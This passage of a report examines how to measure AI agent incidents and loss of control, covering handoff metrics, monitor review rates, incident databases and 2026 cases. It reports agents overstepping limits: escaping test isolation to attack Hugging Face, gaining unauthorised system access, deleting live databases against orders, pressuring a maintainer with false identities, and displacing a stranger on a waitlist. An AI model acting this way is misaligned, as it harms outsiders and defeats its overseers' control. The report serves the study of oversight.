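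Finding such links requires comparing the causes of incidents across companies, and the records are not yet suited to that. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop wanted common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, likewise described the methods and vocabulary for monitoring AI systems in use as being at an early stage.

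### Who decides what AI research to do

These signs rely on past events, so they work badly for a danger that appears suddenly, such as the one Yudkowsky expects. If AI systems took over the research that produces their successors, the first serious mistake might affect every later model. A record of who makes the decisions could show this shift before any harm occurred.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report such a record. "Handoff" is the paper's term for the gradual transfer of AI research to agents. It has three parts: carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as which questions to study or whether to release a model. Public evidence suggests that the leading companies have nearly finished handing over the work itself and have handed over decisions the least.

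Companies would show who sets the direction of research by grading each type of task from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. They would also report how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking permission. Both measures are necessary because even an agent with excellent ideas can do little research without computing power.

Anthropic already reports an overall figure of 26 per cent for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which means that the model does most of a task from a general request while people supervise. This could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, in which case people would still be involved in every project. It could also mean that Claude leads every task in about a quarter of the projects, and people might then lose track of whole projects. Pistillo and colleagues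 therefore want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, and reporting what share gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real performance, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

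Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. That count includes only dedicated safety review, not cases such as a researcher reading the code an agent has just written. The low share is therefore less informative than the number of planted flaws that go undetected.

It also matters how quickly people fix a problem. OpenAI's monitoring system once flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues suggest reporting the whole time until somebody fixes the problem, and treating a sudden increase as an alarm. If an emergency produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish, though a company would presumably speed up.

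Companies would list which of the most important decisions they reserve for people and disclose any of these that an agent made anyway. A human signature would not be enough, since in one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers some deliberately bad proposals from agents and reporting how many they reject. A high and stable rejection rate would be evidence against the claim that people were losing control, even if agents were doing more of the work.

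The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' safeguards and may benefit if governments require more outside checks. Its central criticism is still fair, because the companies hold nearly all of this information and choose what to publish. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive by an outsider so far, did not include a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety. Pistillo and colleagues want NIST's AI centre to set a common standard and independent assessors to verify the reports, some of which could stay confidential.

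## What the incident record of 2025 and 2026 shows

In 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and journalists published hundreds of cases in which software agents did something nobody had asked for. The public record doesn't show how many tasks agents ran in total, so it gives counts of incidents but almost no rates. Some agents did so while a company or government was testing them, often with safeguards switched off, and others while somebody was using a finished product. More incidents in one of these settings are only weak evidence about the other.

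### Thirty incidents or seven hundred

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database holds 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reached 695 by searching two general collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, partly by the names of 98 agent products, and removing the cases that did not fit. Both totals could be accurate, since they depend on what counts as an agent and how serious an event has to be to be included.

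Both general collections are probably far from complete. Of the 979 records the researchers retrieved from them, only 29 were duplicates. If each collection held most of the publicly known agent incidents, the two should overlap much more.

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions and covers harm involving any kind of AI. Incident 1697, for example, is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. An MIT website uses a language model to classify the entries. It labels about half of them as intentional and only 2 per cent as happening before the system's release. The database therefore mostly records everyday use, but much of it is about people misusing AI.

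The AI Incident Database added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), according to its *AI Incident Roundup*. It added 217 in the six months between, or about 108 a quarter, so nearly all of the increase came after April 2026. Some entries concern older events that surfaced late, and the totals don't show how many incidents involved agents.

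The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that builds its entries from news articles. The monitor added one entry when a coding agent deleted a company's database in April 2026. It also added only one, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), when newspapers reported in August that researchers had found over 300 incidents in a month. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The number of incidents could still be growing, because the share would fall if incidents doubled while other AI news tripled.

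*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has a project page on a security vendor's website, lists 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026 and separates real harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but no customer harm was recorded. A month later, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. If a count treats these incidents as equal, it can rise because more researchers are looking for weaknesses, even when harm has not increased.

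False reports seem to be a smaller problem than missing ones. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) checked 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and confirmed 244. Seven remained uncertain and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

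### A fivefold rise on X

The most detailed series on everyday use comes from Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and they looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour with only one of the two elements, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their method had four steps:

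1. They collected 3,391,950 posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5, the score at which scheming or related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error.
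4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and left out experiments, which gave 698 incidents.

There were 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Almost three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post was not entirely credible. In the only incident that scored 8, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

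In a trial on 52 posts, Claude's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers matched each other. But that sample is too small to reveal rare mistakes. If Claude wrongly accepted one post in a thousand, the record could include up to about 180 false incidents, a quarter of the total. Such errors would not explain the growth in incidents, though. At a constant error rate, false incidents would have risen only in proportion to the number of posts Claude read, which grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last.

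Shaffer Shane and colleagues use that 1.7 as a measure of how much more people were discussing the subject. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves about 2.9, so a post about misbehaving AI had become nearly three times as likely to contain good evidence. The remaining factor still isn't a rise in the danger of each task, because people were also using agents more. Roughly,

growth in incidents = growth in use × growth in incidents per task × growth in the share that people post.

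If the 1.7 captures the last factor, the first two multiply to 2.9:

| Growth in agent use over the period | Incidents per task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times as many |
| Doubled | 1.4 times as many |
| Tripled | About 5% fewer |
| Five times as much | About 40% fewer |

Total use is unknown, but it was growing fast. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and OpenClaw, an agent framework involved in several of the published cases, was released only in November 2025. Growth in use could explain some or all of the increase. Dividing by both growth in use and growth in posts about AI may overcorrect, since wider use is one reason people post more about AI.

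Later figures are less dramatic than the headlines about them. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports these figures from findings the observatory gave *The Guardian*. But the researchers had found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so July was about level with late winter. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600. If that total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged roughly 225 a month, and the count doubled in July partly because June was low. If the observatory kept the same method, the monthly count rose steeply until March and has fluctuated since.

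The observatory also depends on people noticing an incident and posting about it on X, and most of those who did so in 2026 were software developers. An agent that mishandles a pensioner's insurance claim without obvious signs of error is unlikely to appear in the data.

### What AI companies and testers disclosed

In the largest known case, agents in a test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment in July 2026, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

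California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the suit alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but that OpenAI assumed the activity was part of the evaluation and continued. It also alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage, and that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in tests but disclosed only 27 of these cases. No court has tested these claims yet. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the suit singles it out for risks the whole field faces.

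According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to organisations' working systems. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the incidents happened during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The earliest occurred in April, and the company disclosed all three on 30 July.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, its first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In October it added four that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical, and it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

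A company that publishes more incidents can look worse than one that publishes fewer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference could reflect how openly the companies report as much as how their agents behave. METR also cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not notice or did not disclose.

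Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these were routine internal tests in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the number can't sensibly be compared with the 698 incidents from X.

### Ten runs out of 122

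The total number of runs is known for the British government's July 2026 test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran, so a rate can be calculated. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. Eurasia Review reports 19 such actions in total. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer, who refused. The investigators found no harm to anyone.

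The interval covers only chance variation between runs of this kind, so it does not make 4.5 per cent a cautious estimate for ordinary products. The runs had reduced safeguards, and the task was a cybersecurity challenge, in which finding a way around an obstacle is often the aim. Booking a hotel is a very different task. Estimating a rate for products would require a random sample of customers' actual requests, run with the normal safeguards on.

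Repeating the test on later models would still be useful because the conditions could stay the same, but 122 runs are too few to show a moderate change. For example, the next models might act without authorisation in four runs instead of ten, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time if nothing had improved.

### Incidents in everyday use

In April 2026, a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder described the loss on X the next day, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Railway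 already gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, and it has since applied the same delay to deletions made by software.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe several other cases. An agent that Amazon's cloud division used internally caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent, which controlled a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. They judge most of the harm in their data to be limited or easy to repair, because agents have mainly worked with code and files that people can restore from backups. The gravest allegation they mention comes from a lawsuit that links a chatbot to a murder-suicide, and it concerns conversations rather than an agent's use of tools.

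The worst losses may have come from misunderstanding rather than scheming. An agent that deletes the wrong database, for example, may have misunderstood its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that this could better explain several of their most serious cases. The remedy depends on the cause, because greater capability should make misunderstandings less frequent but would not by itself stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal.

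In most of these cases, users noticed the harm because it affected their own data or money. Eastern Eye describes an exception, in which an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other person's position. People harmed by someone else's agent often have no way to know that an agent was involved, so a collection built from users' posts probably misses most such cases.

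### Why surveys of firms add little

Companies that sell security products for agents sometimes publish surveys in which most firms report having had an agent incident. The seller benefits from a high figure and chooses how to define an incident, which may include an agent that only gave a wrong answer. Firms that have had trouble may also be more likely to respond.

Even an honest survey with a strict definition would have a more basic flaw: the share of firms with at least one incident depends heavily on how much they use agents. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an incident on each task and every firm runs 100,000 tasks a year, about 63 per cent of firms will have at least one incident in a year. If agents become ten times safer but firms give them ten times as many tasks, the figure will still be about 63 per cent. A survey would be far more informative if it collected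 each firm's number of tasks, number of incidents and largest loss.

### Early warning or better detection

One reading of the record is that these incidents are early warnings of something worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare minor incidents to near misses in aviation. On this view, agents that ignore a command to stop deleting emails could do far more damage once they control payments or equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, takes a similar view of incidents in tests, and in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) it asks whether the leading companies have crossed a shared threshold of capability.

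The other reading is that people have become better at finding and reporting incidents. The observatory's series begins only in October 2025. OpenAI's new disclosure framework began in September 2026, and some of the incidents it disclosed that autumn had happened months earlier. After the prominent attack on Hugging Face, companies had good reason to search their old logs, and such a search will find incidents even if agents are becoming safer.

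Better detection is a good explanation for much of that autumn's wave of disclosures, but not for the events of the summer. Those involved breaking into another company's systems, which a change in reporting could not have caused. For the posts on X, growth in use is a simpler explanation than either reading.

Sorting incidents by when they happened rather than when they were disclosed would help to separate the two readings. If companies searched equally good logs for every month and the incidents were concentrated in recent months, the increase would probably be real, though the counts would still need to be divided by use. However, counts for the latest months will always be too low, because disclosure takes time. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 incidents collected by the security firm Manifold. The median time between an agent's first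 harmful action and the disclosure was 70 days, so a count made at the end of October would miss many incidents that began after August.

### The six signs applied

The record does not show whether incidents of a given severity became more frequent relative to use. It lacks data on how much the systems were used, and the scores in the series from X measure how convincing the evidence is, not how much harm was done. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted their agents at a stable rate over eight months, which is weak evidence against a steep rise in the incident rate for coding agents.

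Incidents during tests have become more severe. In one, hundreds of agents attacked another company and occupied its security team for weeks, which is worse than anything in the earlier public record described here. Anthropic's three cases indicate that this was not the only serious incident. Incidents in everyday use have not become more severe so far. The 2026 deletion at PocketOS closely resembles the 2025 deletion at Replit, and Railway recovered the PocketOS data.

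The reported delays measure different things, so they can't show whether detection is getting slower. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to identify its own agents as the attackers, but months to find or disclose the two critical incidents. According to Infobae, an agent escaped during training on 20 September, and OpenAI announced a pause in its most advanced work five days later.

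There is also no good evidence that agents' actions are becoming harder to reverse. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible is a single measurement, so it can't show a trend. Railway's new delay is a small improvement at one company. Actions could still become harder to reverse if people let agents make more payments, since restoring a backup can't undo a bank transfer.

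Human review has clearly declined in coding, but that decline does not count as the sign if Anthropic is right that its automated check catches more than people did. These incident collections do not record how many decisions a person checked in lending, medicine and other high-stakes uses.

The sign closest to being met is the same failure appearing across suppliers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside systems during tests within a few months of each other, and IST rated three such incidents at the same level on its loss-of-control scale. In everyday use, coding tools from Replit, Cursor, Google and Amazon have all deleted something users wanted to keep.

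Incidents with similar results can still have different causes, and the disclosures seldom give enough detail to tell. IT Brew reports that only 24 per cent of the incidents in Manifold's collection included a full account of the root cause, and 12 per cent the exact version of the model and agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public data omit some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. Classification is uncertain even when details are published. When a language model relabelled 72 incidents for *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, its root-cause labels matched the researchers' in 55.

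The shared cause of the incidents during testing may lie partly in the tests themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute were all running cybersecurity exercises when their agents acted against real targets. If poor isolation was the main problem, better test environments would prevent most of these cases without changing the models. But if the models would also cross such limits during ordinary work, isolating them during tests would protect outsiders only until the companies released them.
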